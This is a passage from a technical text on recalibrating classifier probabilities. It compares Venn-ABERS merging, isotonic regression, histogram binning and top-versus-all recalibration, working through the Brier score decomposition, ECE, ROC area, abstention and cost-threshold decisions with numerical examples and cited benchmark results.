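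If two folds give the pairs (0.50, 0.75) and (0.80, 0.90), the geometric mean of the two p1 values is 0.822 and that of the two values of 1 − p0 is 0.316, so the merged probability is 0.722. Merging each pair separately gives 0.60 and 0.818, with odds of 1.5 and 4.5. The geometric mean of these odds is 2.60, which also corresponds to 0.722, so the cross-fold rule is equivalent to averaging the separate probabilities in log-odds. The ordinary average of 0.60 and 0.818 is 0.709. When all the separate probabilities lie on the same side of one half, averaging log-odds never gives a result closer to one half than ordinary averaging does.

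The Brier version lacks this advantage. It is the ordinary average of the K separately merged probabilities, and ordinary averaging can cause underconfidence of its own.

### Averaging calibrated forecasts

Suppose half of all emails are spam and two filters judge them, one from the text and the other from the sender's address. Each filter gives a spam probability of 0.8 to 80% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail, and 0.2 to the rest. Both filters are calibrated, and their mistakes are independent within each kind of email. When both give an email 0.8, the average is 0.8, but the true spam rate is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94, because two independent pieces of evidence are stronger than one. When the filters disagree, the average is 0.5, which is correct. The average is therefore underconfident whenever the filters agree, which is 68% of the time.

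Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that if the separate forecasts are neither overconfident nor underconfident, their average is underconfident by exactly twice their expected disagreement.

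For the Brier score, disagreement is the mean squared distance of the forecasts from their average. The two filters are each 0.3 from the average in 32% of cases, so the expected disagreement is 0.32 × 0.09 = 0.0288. If the average's probabilities were correct, its expected Brier score would be 0.189. Its actual expected score is 0.131, lower by 0.0576, or twice the disagreement, so the average is underconfident. Each filter alone has a worse expected score of 0.16.

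Averaging log-odds does not solve this problem. Two probabilities of 0.8 each have odds of 4, and the geometric mean of those odds is still 4, whereas the correct odds are 16. In cross-fold Venn-ABERS the effect should usually be small, since the models share most of their training data and tend to agree. If their probabilities typically lie 0.03 from the average, twice the disagreement is only 0.0018.

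Averaging can also improve calibration. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites work by Hora showing that when the members are overconfident, their average may be better calibrated than they are, because the loss of sharpness offsets their overconfidence. When the members are already calibrated, the average's underconfidence can be corrected by recalibrating after averaging. Ranjan and Gneiting do this by passing the average through a flexible curve based on the beta distribution. In the example, an isotonic fit to the averages would turn 0.8 into about 0.94.

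The order of averaging and recalibration matters in practice. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, and either each tree or the whole forest can be recalibrated. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, cite two studies in which recalibrating each member before averaging gave worse final calibration, sometimes worse than no recalibration. The theory predicts this, since each member's overconfidence had been offsetting the underconfidence that averaging introduces.

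The evidence on using Laplace's formula inside the trees is mixed. Applying it to each leaf gives (a + 1)/(N + 2), the same shrinkage as the log-loss merging rule. An earlier study by Boström found that it could harm a forest's accuracy and Brier score, while Shaker and Hüllermeier found a significant effect on log loss and ECE and recommend it as a possible improvement. Shrinking every tree's estimates and then averaging them pulls the probabilities towards the middle twice, which may be too much for a forest that was not already overconfident.

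### A map fitted to the wrong cases

A recalibration map that fits its data perfectly can still be underconfident when the cases it is applied to are easier for the classifier than those in that data.

One cause of underconfidence is a popular shortcut in which the user fits a single map to the pooled scores of several models, as in cross-calibration, but then trains a final model on all the data and applies the map to that one. Scikit-learn offers this as an option. The final model has more training data than the models used to fit the map, so it is usually a little better, and a given score from it is then stronger evidence than the same score from those models.

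Suppose the scores of positive cases are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of negative cases have a mean of −1 and the same spread. If both classes are equally common, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.832, and the sign of the score is right 84% of the time. If the final model moves the means to 1.2 and −1.2, it is right 88% of the time, and a score of 0.8 now corresponds to 0.872. The old calibration map still gives 0.832, which is underconfident by 0.04. The gap is smaller if the extra data improve accuracy less. If the extra data mainly stretch the scale of the scores, the old map can be overconfident instead. Cross-fold Venn-ABERS avoids the mismatch because it calibrates each model on scores from that same model.

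Underconfidence can also arise when the calibration set is harder than the cases in use. Suppose that, among emails with a particular score, 95% of ordinary ones and 65% of ambiguous ones are spam. If a company builds its calibration set from messages that users reported as doubtful, half of the emails with that score might be ambiguous, and the map gives 0.80. If only a tenth are ambiguous in real traffic, the true rate is 0.92. A calibration set that is easier than the cases in use causes overconfidence in the same way. The width of a Venn-ABERS interval doesn't reveal the mismatch, because it depends only on the calibration set. More calibration data of the same kind doesn't correct it either, whereas the pull from merging disappears as the blocks grow.

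### The opposite error

Plain isotonic regression errs towards overconfidence at the ends of the range, which can do serious harm in some applications. Ballinari and Bearth studied estimates of a treatment's average effect from data in which people were not assigned to the treatment at random. The estimator they used divides by each person's estimated probability of receiving the treatment, or of not receiving it, so a probability close to 0 or 1 can give one person an enormous weight.

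They simulated 1,000 samples of 2,000 people in each of six artificial settings and recalibrated these probabilities in several ways. In the easiest setting, the true probability of treatment always lay between 27% and 73%. With a random forest, the root mean squared error of the estimated effect was 0.050 without recalibration, 0.048 with merged Venn-ABERS probabilities and 1.216 with isotonic regression. Ballinari and Bearth attribute isotonic regression's large error to probabilities that it pushed to 0 or 1. Those probabilities were overconfident, since the true ones were never close to 0 or 1.

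The merged probability cannot fall below 1/(k₋ + 2), so no treated person's weight can exceed k₋ + 2. This limit also helped in harder settings. In one where the outcome and the treatment probability both depended on people's characteristics in complicated ways, a linear method had an error of 0.141 without recalibration, 0.059 with merged Venn-ABERS and 1.516 with isotonic regression. Here a small, systematic pull towards one half is worth accepting to avoid a few values that cause very large errors.

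### Measured or only derived?

The clearest test for underconfidence would be to compare the signed error (the mean confidence minus the share of correct predictions) for the same classifier after each method. Published experiments rarely report the signed error. Vovk and colleagues did not check calibration directly, reasoning that miscalibration raises the log loss and the Brier score. Shaker and Hüllermeier compared methods on 30 real data sets by accuracy, Brier score, log loss and ECE, and the lane-change study also used ECE. The ECE uses absolute gaps, so a method underconfident by 0.05 everywhere has the same ECE as one overconfident by 0.05 everywhere. The argument that merged Venn-ABERS probabilities tend to be underconfident is therefore mostly algebraic.

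One published result fits the algebra closely. Vovk and Petej tested the full version, which retrains the classifier with each possible label, on a data set of 57 labour agreements. Logistic regression alone had a root mean squared error of 0.294. After Venn-ABERS and merging, the error was 0.498 and the log loss 0.687. Giving every case a probability of one half yields 0.5 and 0.693, so the merged probabilities were barely better than that, although the classifier's scores were useful.

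The likely reason is that logistic regression, trained on so few cases, can fit the new case with either label. The pair is then close to 0 and 1, and either rule merges it to about one half. The simplified version, which trains the classifier only once, had an error of 0.287 and a log loss of 0.297 on the same data. The example is extreme because it combines a tiny data set with the version of the method most sensitive to a flexible classifier. With 1,000 calibration cases and the inductive version, Vovk and colleagues found that merging did not reduce accuracy, and the merged probabilities had slightly lower Brier scores than isotonic regression.

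### Underconfidence on purpose

Underconfidence can also be a goal. If a system sends uncertain predictions to a human reviewer, confident wrong predictions are the most dangerous because nobody checks them. In October 2025, Gharoun and colleagues proposed dual calibration, a method that lowers the confidence of predictions it flags as likely to be wrong. They tested it on image classifiers.

The method needs a third set of labelled images besides the training and calibration sets. For each new image, it finds the 20 most similar images in this set, based on the features that the network extracts. It then uses the probabilities that the network gave to the true classes of these neighbours to set a cut-off for the new image. If exactly one class passes the cut-off and it is the network's prediction, the method treats the prediction as probably correct, and otherwise as probably incorrect.

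Probably correct predictions get an ordinary isotonic fit, one class at a time. For the others, the fit does not use the true labels. Its target for a class with probability p is

βp + (1 − β)/C,

where C is the number of classes and β is a number between 0 and 1, which Gharoun and colleagues chose by random search for the best results on their measures of uncertainty. This target already rises with p, so isotonic regression has nothing to pool and simply returns it. The second calibrator is therefore a plain average of the network's probability and the uniform value 1/C. The merging rules have the same form with 1/2 in place of 1/C, but their weight shrinks as calibration data accumulate, while β stays fixed.

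The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes that can also be grouped into 20. The features came from two large pre-trained networks, BiT and CoAtNet. A prediction counted as confident if its entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes, was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over 30 runs. The first number in each entry is for ordinary isotonic regression and the second is for dual calibration.

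| Images and network | ECE (%) | Confident and wrong (% of all) | Confident and right (% of all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BiT | 0.5 → 3.6 | 2.6 → 1.7 | 80.4 → 76.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes, BiT | 2.0 → 6.5 | 6.7 → 2.4 | 63.0 → 50.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes, BiT | 3.9 → 9.9 | 10.0 → 6.4 | 53.5 → 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10, CoAtNet | 0.2 → 0.4 | 2.8 → 2.6 | 87.0 → 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes, CoAtNet | 2.2 → 6.7 | 5.5 → 3.4 | 63.9 → 56.5 |
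| CIFAR-100, 100 classes, CoAtNet | 2.8 → 5.1 | 10.6 → 5.5 | 59.8 → 50.4 |

In every row, confident mistakes became rarer and the ECE rose, a trade that Gharoun and colleagues present as deliberate. For every 100 images in the second row, the method removed 4.3 confident mistakes and sent 12.5 correct predictions to review, almost three for each mistake avoided.

Lowering the entropy threshold achieves much of the same reduction in confident mistakes without a new method. In the same setting, ordinary isotonic regression with a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.4 had 3.2% confident mistakes and 52.3% confident correct predictions, compared with 2.4% and 50.5% for dual calibration at 0.4. Dual calibration still looks somewhat better, probably because the neighbouring images add information that the network's own probabilities lack, but its advantage over the stricter threshold is far smaller than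 the fall from 6.7% to 2.4%.

The sorting step is also imprecise. In the second row, the method labelled 47% of the predictions as probably incorrect, but 62% of those were correct. Calibrating that group against its true labels would give it an average confidence of about 0.62. Pushing the confidence below that makes it too low, and moving the review threshold on calibrated probabilities gives the same protection.

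## Why improving one measure of confidence may not improve another

Dual calibration reduced confident mistakes but raised the ECE, a trade-off that Gharoun and colleagues chose deliberately. Such trade-offs are often unintended. A recalibration method can lower the ECE but raise the Brier score on the same new cases, or improve both while the log loss becomes infinite. Splitting the Brier score into parts shows where such disagreements between measures come from.

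### The three parts of the Brier score

Write f for the probability that a classifier states, q for the true rate of positives among the cases that receive f, and π for the overall share of positives. The expected Brier score is then

E(f − Y)² = E(f − q)² − E(q − π)² + π(1 − π).

The first term, *miscalibration*, is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the true rate. The ECE averages the same gap without squaring it. The second term, *discrimination*, is large when the classifier sorts cases into groups whose true rates lie far from the overall share. It is subtracted, so more discrimination lowers the score. The last term, *uncertainty*, is the score of a forecaster who states π every time, and it doesn't depend on the classifier.

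Suppose a filter gives half of all emails a spam probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.2, and 75% of the first group and 25% of the second are actually spam. Miscalibration is the average of 0.15² and 0.05², or 0.0125. Discrimination is 0.25² = 0.0625, and uncertainty is 0.25. The Brier score is therefore 0.0125 − 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.20.

The formula follows from nearly the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper. Among cases with the same f, the expected score is (f − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaged over all cases, q(1 − q) equals uncertainty minus discrimination, which many papers call *refinement error*. The log loss splits in the same way, with other measures of distance in place of the squares. For this filter, the log loss is 0.050 − 0.131 + 0.693 = 0.612.

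A recalibration map's only input is f, so it must treat all emails with a 0.9 alike, and the best it can do is give them their true rate of 0.75. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for every proper scoring rule, the refinement error is the lowest expected loss that any map of the classifier's output can reach, and miscalibration is the classifier's loss above that minimum. The best map lowers the filter's loss from 0.20 to 0.1875. Lowering it further would require new information, such as the sender's address.

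A recalibration map can, however, lose information. Strictly increasing maps, such as temperature scaling, leave discrimination unchanged because they give different outputs different values, but isotonic regression gives every output in a block the same value. If two equally common outputs have true rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and the map turns both into 0.4, the Brier score on those cases is 0.01 worse than if each had been mapped to its true rate.

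### A perfect calibration error with no use

The constant forecast from the first section, which gives every case the overall share of positives, removes every distinction between cases. For the filter above, it gives every email 0.5. The ECE falls from 0.10 to 0, but the Brier score worsens from 0.20 to 0.25. In the *CalArena* benchmark, Berta and colleagues call this the easiest way to calibrate any classifier, so they rank methods by the change in a proper score.

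The ECE can also be worse for a forecaster who knows more. Suppose it rains on 75% of days. One forecaster says 75% every day and has an ECE of 0. Another says 76% when it will rain and 74% when it will stay dry. It always rains when the second forecaster says 76% and never when they say 74%, so their ECE is 0.75 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.74 = 0.365, although anyone who kept a record of these forecasts could soon predict the weather perfectly. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.180 compared with 0.1875 for the first.

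This is a variation on an example by Rossellini and colleagues, in which the forecaster states the lower probability on the rainy days. Isotonic regression cannot reverse an order, so it would pool that forecaster's two values back into 75% and lose the information about which days are rainy.

In real data the true rates are unknown, so the three parts have to be estimated. A common method, due to Dimitriadis and colleagues, runs PAV on the test cases themselves and counts the drop in the Brier score as miscalibration. For the 86 rain forecasts at Niamey, this gives a miscalibration of 0.066 and a discrimination of 0.044. Because miscalibration is larger, the forecasts scored worse than a constant forecast even though they contained useful information.

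The miscalibration estimate is too high on small samples because PAV also fits the noise. In the ten-case example it is 0.049, and the same ten cases would give that value even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated.

### Histogram binning on CIFAR-100

Resin's case study examines how far calibration and usefulness can diverge on real classifiers. In 2022, Gupta and Ramdas had compared recalibration methods for image classifiers by a version of the ECE that checks one class at a time. Histogram binning came out best, provided that the user skipped normalisation, which rescales an image's class probabilities so that they add up to 1. They called this one of their most striking findings, but reported neither accuracy nor a proper score.

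Resin computed both from the outputs of their seven networks. The table gives the averages for CIFAR-100. The first three columns of numbers are per-class values multiplied by 100. Uncertainty is 0.99 on this scale because each class makes up 1% of the images.

| Method | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.327 | 0.039 | 0.702 | 77.5% |
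| Histogram binning, not normalised | 0.865 | 0.003 | 0.128 | 48.3% |
| Histogram binning, normalised | 0.532 | 0.036 | 0.494 | 48.3% |
| Isotonic regression, not normalised | 0.333 | 0.021 | 0.677 | 77.0% |
| Isotonic regression, normalised | 0.324 | 0.034 | 0.699 | 77.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression, normalised | 0.320 | 0.033 | 0.703 | 77.3% |

Unnormalised binning removed more than nine tenths of the miscalibration, but it more than doubled the Brier score and raised the share of images the networks misclassified from 22.5% to 51.7%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 89.0%.

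The likely cause is the width of the bins. Only 1% of the images belong to any one class. If the top bin for that class holds 7% of the images, at most one in seven of them can be positive. An image with a network confidence of 99% then receives a probability of at most 14%, the same as an image in that bin with a much lower confidence. Several classes can then tie for the same image, and the choice among them is left to chance. If a top bin of that size contained every positive, the discrimination would be 0.13, which is close to the figure in the table.

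Isotonic regression chooses its own blocks and can make the top one narrow, so it kept accuracy near 77%. Without normalisation, miscalibration fell from 0.039 to 0.021, but ties still reduced discrimination by slightly more, so the Brier score ended a little worse than before. Resin's smoothed version, which joins the blocks with straight lines, kept the discrimination and had the best Brier score in the table, about 2% better than with no recalibration. Most of the networks' Brier score was refinement error, which no recalibration map could have reduced.

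Miscalibration can be defined in more than one way. The table measures it for each class separately. A stricter definition requires the whole list of 100 probabilities to match the true frequencies, which is impossible for an image whose probabilities don't add up to 1. Unnormalised binning had the lowest calibration error when each class was measured separately, but with an estimate designed for the stricter definition, Resin found that it had the highest, at 0.331, about ten times that of the original networks.

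The same divergence appears with two classes. The largest set of two-class experiments in *CalArena* has 832 combinations of a model and a data set. The table shows the average improvement on new cases for four methods, with a minus sign where the measure got worse.

| Method | ECE (15 bins) | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning, equal-sized bins | 0.0244 | −0.0044 | −0.125 |
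| Isotonic regression | 0.0181 | 0.0023 | −0.162 |
| Venn-ABERS, merged | 0.0141 | 0.0028 | 0.016 |
| Centred isotonic regression | 0.0110 | 0.0030 | −0.162 |

The ECE and the Brier score put the four methods in exactly opposite orders. Histogram binning has the worst Brier score, and the other three methods differ by far less than their margins of error, so their order means little. A user who chose by ECE would have picked histogram binning, the only one of the four that made the probabilities worse overall. Berta and colleagues point out that an ECE computed with bins favours methods that work with bins. The log loss gives a third ranking, in which isotonic regression does badly because it outputs probabilities of 0 and 1, which Venn-ABERS avoids.

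### Ranking

Many uses of a classifier need only a ranking of cases. A search engine puts the most likely results first, and a fraud team with time for 50 cases a day wants the 50 most suspicious. The usual measure of ranking quality is the *ROC curve*, which plots the share of positives correctly flagged against the share of negatives wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half.

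A non-decreasing map can tie two cases with different scores but never reverse their order. In the ten-case example, the raw scores correctly order 20 of the 25 pairs of a positive and a negative case, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.80. The isotonic fit ties the positive case at 0.25 with the negatives at 0.35 and 0.45, and the positives at 0.55 and 0.65 with the negative at 0.75. The raw scores had ordered these four pairs incorrectly, and each tie counts as half a correct pair, so the total rises to 22 and the area to 0.88.

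On the data used for fitting, isotonic regression never lowers the area under the ROC curve. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, proved that the ROC curve of the isotonic fit is the *convex hull* of the original curve, the line a string would follow if stretched over the top. They changed the axes of the cumulative sum diagram from counts of cases and positives to shares of negatives and positives. This turns the diagram into the ROC curve, and the string stretched under the diagram becomes the hull above the curve.

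The rise from 0.80 to 0.88 comes from the straight lines between points on the curve, and no threshold works better than before. The raw scores gave eleven points, of which the isotonic fit keeps the five at the corners of the hull. The lines between those five represent choosing at random among tied cases. To catch 60% of the positives in the example, a user of the isotonic values has to flag both cases with the value 1 and then draw at random from the three tied at 2/3. On average this flags 10% of the negatives, compared with 20% for the corresponding threshold on the raw scores. The random draw does better on these ten cases only because the raw scores happened to rank the negative at 0.75 above two positives.

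On new cases, the ties that isotonic regression creates usually lower the area under the ROC curve. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the area is 0.833. The isotonic fit to the ten cases lowers it to 0.810, because it discards the information that the scores carry within each block. The merged Venn-ABERS probabilities from the same ten cases take nine different values instead of four, and their area is 0.826. The isotonic fit also raises the Brier score on new cases by 0.010, of which 0.004 is new miscalibration and 0.006 is lost discrimination.

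Berta and colleagues nonetheless present the order restriction as protection against overfitting, and it is, compared with binning that ignores the order. Their algorithm builds the isotonic fit from the top down. It starts with all cases in one block and splits a block where the labels on the two sides differ most, as long as the values keep rising. The ten cases go from one block with the value 1/2 to two blocks with 1/5 and 4/5, and then to the four blocks of the isotonic fit. The algorithm stops there because no further split would keep the values in order. For the evenly spread classifier, the Brier score on new cases falls from 0.25 to 0.19 to 0.177. Without the restriction, the splitting could go on until each case had its own block, with its label as the value, and the score would rise to 0.35.

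Their measurements show this pattern on real data, the Covertype records of forest cover. After a logistic regression on two of the cover types, binning without an order restriction overfitted the calibration set once the bins became narrow, while the isotonic algorithm stopped at about the point where the test log loss was lowest. They smoothed the share of positives in each block with Laplace's formula to avoid infinite losses.

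With three or more classes, there is no single order to preserve. The paper's ROC-regularised method therefore accepts a split only if thresholds on the old probabilities could have divided the cases the same way. On three and four cover types, it again stopped near the lowest test loss and needed fewer bins than the unrestricted method. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one data set and one kind of classifier. *CalArena* left the method out because it is too slow when there are many classes.

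### Abstention

Some systems answer only when they are confident and pass the remaining cases to a person. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers, and ties limit which coverages are possible. With the ten isotonic values, a filter that flags only the likeliest spam can flag the top 20%, 50%, 80% or 100%. A system that answers "positive" or "negative" and abstains in between can cover only 40% or 100%, because values of 0 and 1 both mean a confidence of 1, and values of 1/3 and 2/3 both mean a confidence of 2/3. With the raw scores, this system could change its coverage in steps of 20%.

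This matters when the reviewers' time is fixed. Suppose they can handle half of all cases, so the system must answer the other half, and the classifier is the perfectly calibrated one. Using the raw scores, the system answers every case below 0.25 or above 0.75 and is right 87.5% of the time. Using the isotonic values, it first answers the 40% of cases with a confidence of 1 and gets 90% of them right. It must then draw another 10% of all cases at random from the rest, where it is right only 65% of the time, which lowers its overall accuracy to 85%. The Venn-ABERS probabilities allow a coverage of 10%, 30%, 50%, 90% or 100%, and at 50% they select the same cases as the raw scores.

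Recalibration can also improve the choice of which cases to send to a reviewer. A non-decreasing map keeps the order of the spam probabilities, but it can change the order of the confidences, because confidence is the probability of the more likely class. Suppose emails with a score of 0.9 are spam 75% of the time and emails with a score of 0.2 are spam 10% of the time. Before recalibration, the filter is more confident about the first kind (0.9 against 0.8). After recalibration, it is less confident about the first kind (0.75 against 0.9), so it sends those emails to the reviewer, which is right because it misclassifies them more often. Recalibrating before abstaining therefore helps most when a classifier is overconfident about one class but not the other.

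Other systems fix a confidence threshold instead of the coverage, for example by answering whenever the estimated chance of being right is at least 80%. Errors in the probabilities can then change the coverage. With the ten calibration cases, the system answers 40% of new cases if it uses the isotonic values and none if it uses the Venn-ABERS probabilities, which all lie between 0.25 and 0.75. The correct coverage for the perfectly calibrated classifier is 40%, so isotonic regression gives the right coverage even though its stated confidence of 1 is too high.

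### Decisions with a cost threshold

For a user with costs of c for a false positive and d for a missed positive, all that matters is the side of the threshold t = c/(c + d) on which the probability falls. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, worked out what errors in the probabilities cost such a user. Among cases with the same stated probability and a true rate of q, miscalibration costs

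(c + d) · |q − t|

per case if the stated probability and q lie on opposite sides of t, and nothing otherwise.

The spam filter from the first section assigns a probability of 0.9 to emails that are spam 75% of the time. If blocking a legitimate email has a loss of 4 and letting spam through has a loss of 1, the threshold for blocking is 0.8. The filter blocks these emails when it should let them through, which adds 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the expected loss per email. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5. Both 0.9 and 0.75 are above it, so the filter makes the right decision and there is no extra loss. Only a calibrated classifier avoids extra loss at every threshold.

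When the true rate never falls as the score rises, moving the threshold works as well as recalibrating. Deleting only the emails that score above the point where the true rate reaches 0.8 leads to the same decisions as recalibrating and then applying a threshold of 0.8. Finding that point takes the same calibration data, but recalibration lets the user change the costs later without another search.

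Recalibration does not remove the loss that comes from giving different kinds of email the same score. In the earlier example, the emails scored 0.9 come half from strangers (90% spam) and half from known senders (50% spam), so 70% are spam overall. The raw filter deletes all of them, at an average loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.20. The recalibrated filter gives them a score of 0.7 and lets them all through, at an average loss of 0.70. Someone who knew the sender would delete the strangers' emails and keep the others, at an average loss of 0.45. Recalibration therefore removes 0.50 of the raw filter's excess loss of 0.75. The remaining 0.25 is there because both kinds of email still share a score.

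Perez-Lebel and colleagues call that remainder *grouping regret*. It depends on how widely the true probabilities vary among cases with the same score, and it matters most when the recalibrated probability is close to the threshold. If the recalibrated probability equals the threshold and the true probabilities have variance V, the loss per case is between V and √V/2, in units of c + d. For the two kinds of email, V is 0.04, so the loss would be between 0.04 and 0.10. Far from the threshold, the same variance may cause no loss, because the true probabilities can all lie on the same side of it.

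The theory was tested on hate-speech detection, where missing a hateful post harms a platform's reputation and flagging a harmless one loses it content and users. Six pre-trained language models scored posts from 14 data sets, and the user's threshold was set to 11 values between 0.01 and 0.99. Isotonic regression gave larger gains than the four other recalibration methods (Platt scaling, histogram binning and two newer ones) and ran at least ten times as fast as any of them.

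Methods that used the posts again did better still. *Fine-tuning* retrained the last layer of the language model, and *stacking* trained a new classifier on the post's features together with the old probability. Stacking with boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. A faster method, which computed the share of positives separately for each combination of score and region of the feature space, gained less than fine-tuning or stacking. The paper concludes that better recalibration methods soon stop improving decisions and that further effort should go into reducing the grouping regret.

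The study also found that an estimate of the calibration loss at the user's own threshold explained 88% of the variation in the gain from isotonic regression. The ECE and three other calibration errors explained very little of the variation in gain for any recalibration method. This is consistent with a proof by Rossellini and colleagues that, with costs scaled to add up to 1, no map of the score can improve a threshold decision by more than the ECE. A small ECE therefore guarantees that recalibration can gain little, but we can't tell from a large ECE whether any of the errors cross the threshold.

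These gains come from models applied to data sets they were not trained for, where the probabilities had much room to improve. In Liu's advertising study, the models were nearly calibrated from the start, and recalibration barely changed the simulated profits.

### Which measure for which use

If people will read the probabilities, or another program will calculate with them, the right measure is a proper scoring rule computed on cases not used for fitting. The Brier score suits most purposes. The log loss is better where false certainty does disproportionate harm, as it did in Ballinari and Bearth's treatment estimates. Unclipped isotonic regression is then unsuitable, because it can output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and the log loss is infinite when such a prediction is wrong. An estimate of miscalibration can then help explain why a score is poor.

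Classifiers should be compared by the same measure, but after recalibration. A filter with a Brier score of 0.20 that recalibration can lower to 0.1875 is a better choice than a calibrated filter at 0.19. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues apply this reasoning to deciding when to stop training. Their networks reached their lowest miscalibration and their lowest refinement error at different points in training, and the usual practice of stopping at the lowest validation loss missed both. They instead stop at the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. This usually lowered the final log loss on tabular data sets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results on smaller ones were noisier.

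The raw scores are enough for ranking, and the ROC area on new cases is the measure to monitor. There is no reason to apply isotonic regression before listing the top 50 cases. If the list must also show probabilities, the system can sort by the raw score and display the recalibrated value next to it.

When a classifier can abstain and leave cases to reviewers, methods should be compared by their error rates at the coverage the reviewers can support. If the classifier is overconfident about only one class, cases should be selected by recalibrated confidence, with ties broken by the raw score. If the classifier instead abstains below a fixed confidence threshold, its confidences need to be well calibrated near that threshold.

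When a decision has known and stable costs, the relevant measure is the average cost at that threshold, and a user with calibration data can choose the cut-off on the raw score that gives the lowest average cost. Recalibration is useful when costs vary from case to case, as with the charity whose likely gifts ranged from $10 to $50. If the recalibrated probabilities cluster near the threshold and mistakes are still expensive, recalibrating the same score again will not help, and the money is better spent on fine-tuning or on new information about the cases.

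## Many classes and the confidence of language models

Isotonic regression and Venn-ABERS predictors both turn a single score into the probability of a yes-or-no event. But a photo classifier with 1,000 categories gives every image 1,000 scores, and a chatbot can answer a question in countless ways. Applying either method to such problems requires breaking them into yes-or-no events, and the choice of events determines what the recalibrated probabilities mean.

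### One map per class

*One-versus-rest* recalibration, which Zadrozny and Elkan suggested in 2002, treats every class as a separate yes-or-no problem. Suppose a filter sorts emails into spam, newsletters and personal mail, and gives each email three scores that add up to 1. To recalibrate the spam scores, the user labels the spam emails in the calibration set 1 and all the others 0, then fits a map from scores to these labels. The user does the same for the other two classes. Because the maps are fitted separately, the three probabilities for a new email need not add up to 1, so the user usually divides each by their total.

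That division disturbs the calibration of each class. In the table below, half of all emails are of type A and half of type B, and the calibration set is large enough that each map gives the exact rates.

| | Spam | Newsletter | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A: scores | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Type A: true rates | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Type A: after the three maps | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Type A: after rescaling | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
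| Type B: scores | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Type B: true rates | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Type B: after the three maps | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Type B: after rescaling | 0.545 | 0.182 | 0.273 |

Both types have a spam score of 0.6, so the spam map assigns both their average spam rate, 0.6. Each map is perfectly calibrated on its own, but the probabilities add up to 0.9 for type A and 1.1 for type B. After rescaling to sum to 1, type A has a spam probability of 0.667 against a true rate of 0.7, and type B has 0.545 against 0.5. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.04 for spam and from 0 to 0.02 for each of the other classes.

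The rescaled probabilities are still the better forecasts. Their Brier score, summed over the three classes, is 0.542, compared with 0.550 before rescaling. The score improves because the totals of 0.9 and 1.1 separate two types of email that the spam score alone cannot tell apart. Normalising the probabilities from isotonic regression on CIFAR-100 likewise raised the miscalibration and lowered the Brier score.

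One-versus-rest calibration has few positive cases per class when there are many classes. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A calibration set of 25,000 images has only 25 positives for each class. With 25 positives, a merged Venn-ABERS probability can't exceed 26/27, or about 0.963, however high the classifier's confidence.

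Separate maps can also change the predicted class. If the spam map turns 0.45 into 0.40 and the newsletter map turns 0.40 into 0.50, an email that was labeled spam is now labeled a newsletter. Such a switch may correct a bias of the classifier if the maps are accurate, but noisy maps switch answers at random. Le Coz and colleagues found that accuracy often fell.

### One map for the chosen answer

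Le Coz and colleagues propose a different reduction, *top-versus-all*, which recalibrates only the probability that the classifier's prediction is correct. It keeps the prediction itself, so accuracy cannot change. The score is the highest class probability, and the label is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 otherwise. All classes share one map. If a classifier is right on 80% of the 25,000 ImageNet images, the map is fitted to 20,000 positives and 5,000 negatives.

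The table shows the ECE of the highest probability, in percent, for four families of image networks.

| Data set | Classes | Network family | No recalibration | Isotonic, one-versus-rest | Isotonic, top-versus-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Convolutional | 1.77 | 1.12 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | Convolutional | 6.04 | 5.33 | 1.38 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | ResNet | 15.26 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
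| ImageNet-21K | 10,450 | MobileNetV3 | 12.34 | 2.00 | 0.21 |

On text data sets with only three classes, the gain for isotonic regression was small, and on one of them the ECE rose from 1.50% to 1.55%.

Top-versus-all lowered the Brier score of most methods but not that of isotonic regression. The three-class example suggests why. Both types of email have a top score of 0.6, so top-versus-all gives both a confidence of 0.6, which is right on average and has an ECE of 0. The rescaled one-versus-rest probabilities have an ECE of 0.04 but differ between the two types, and their Brier score for the event "spam is the right answer" is 0.232, compared with 0.240 for top-versus-all.

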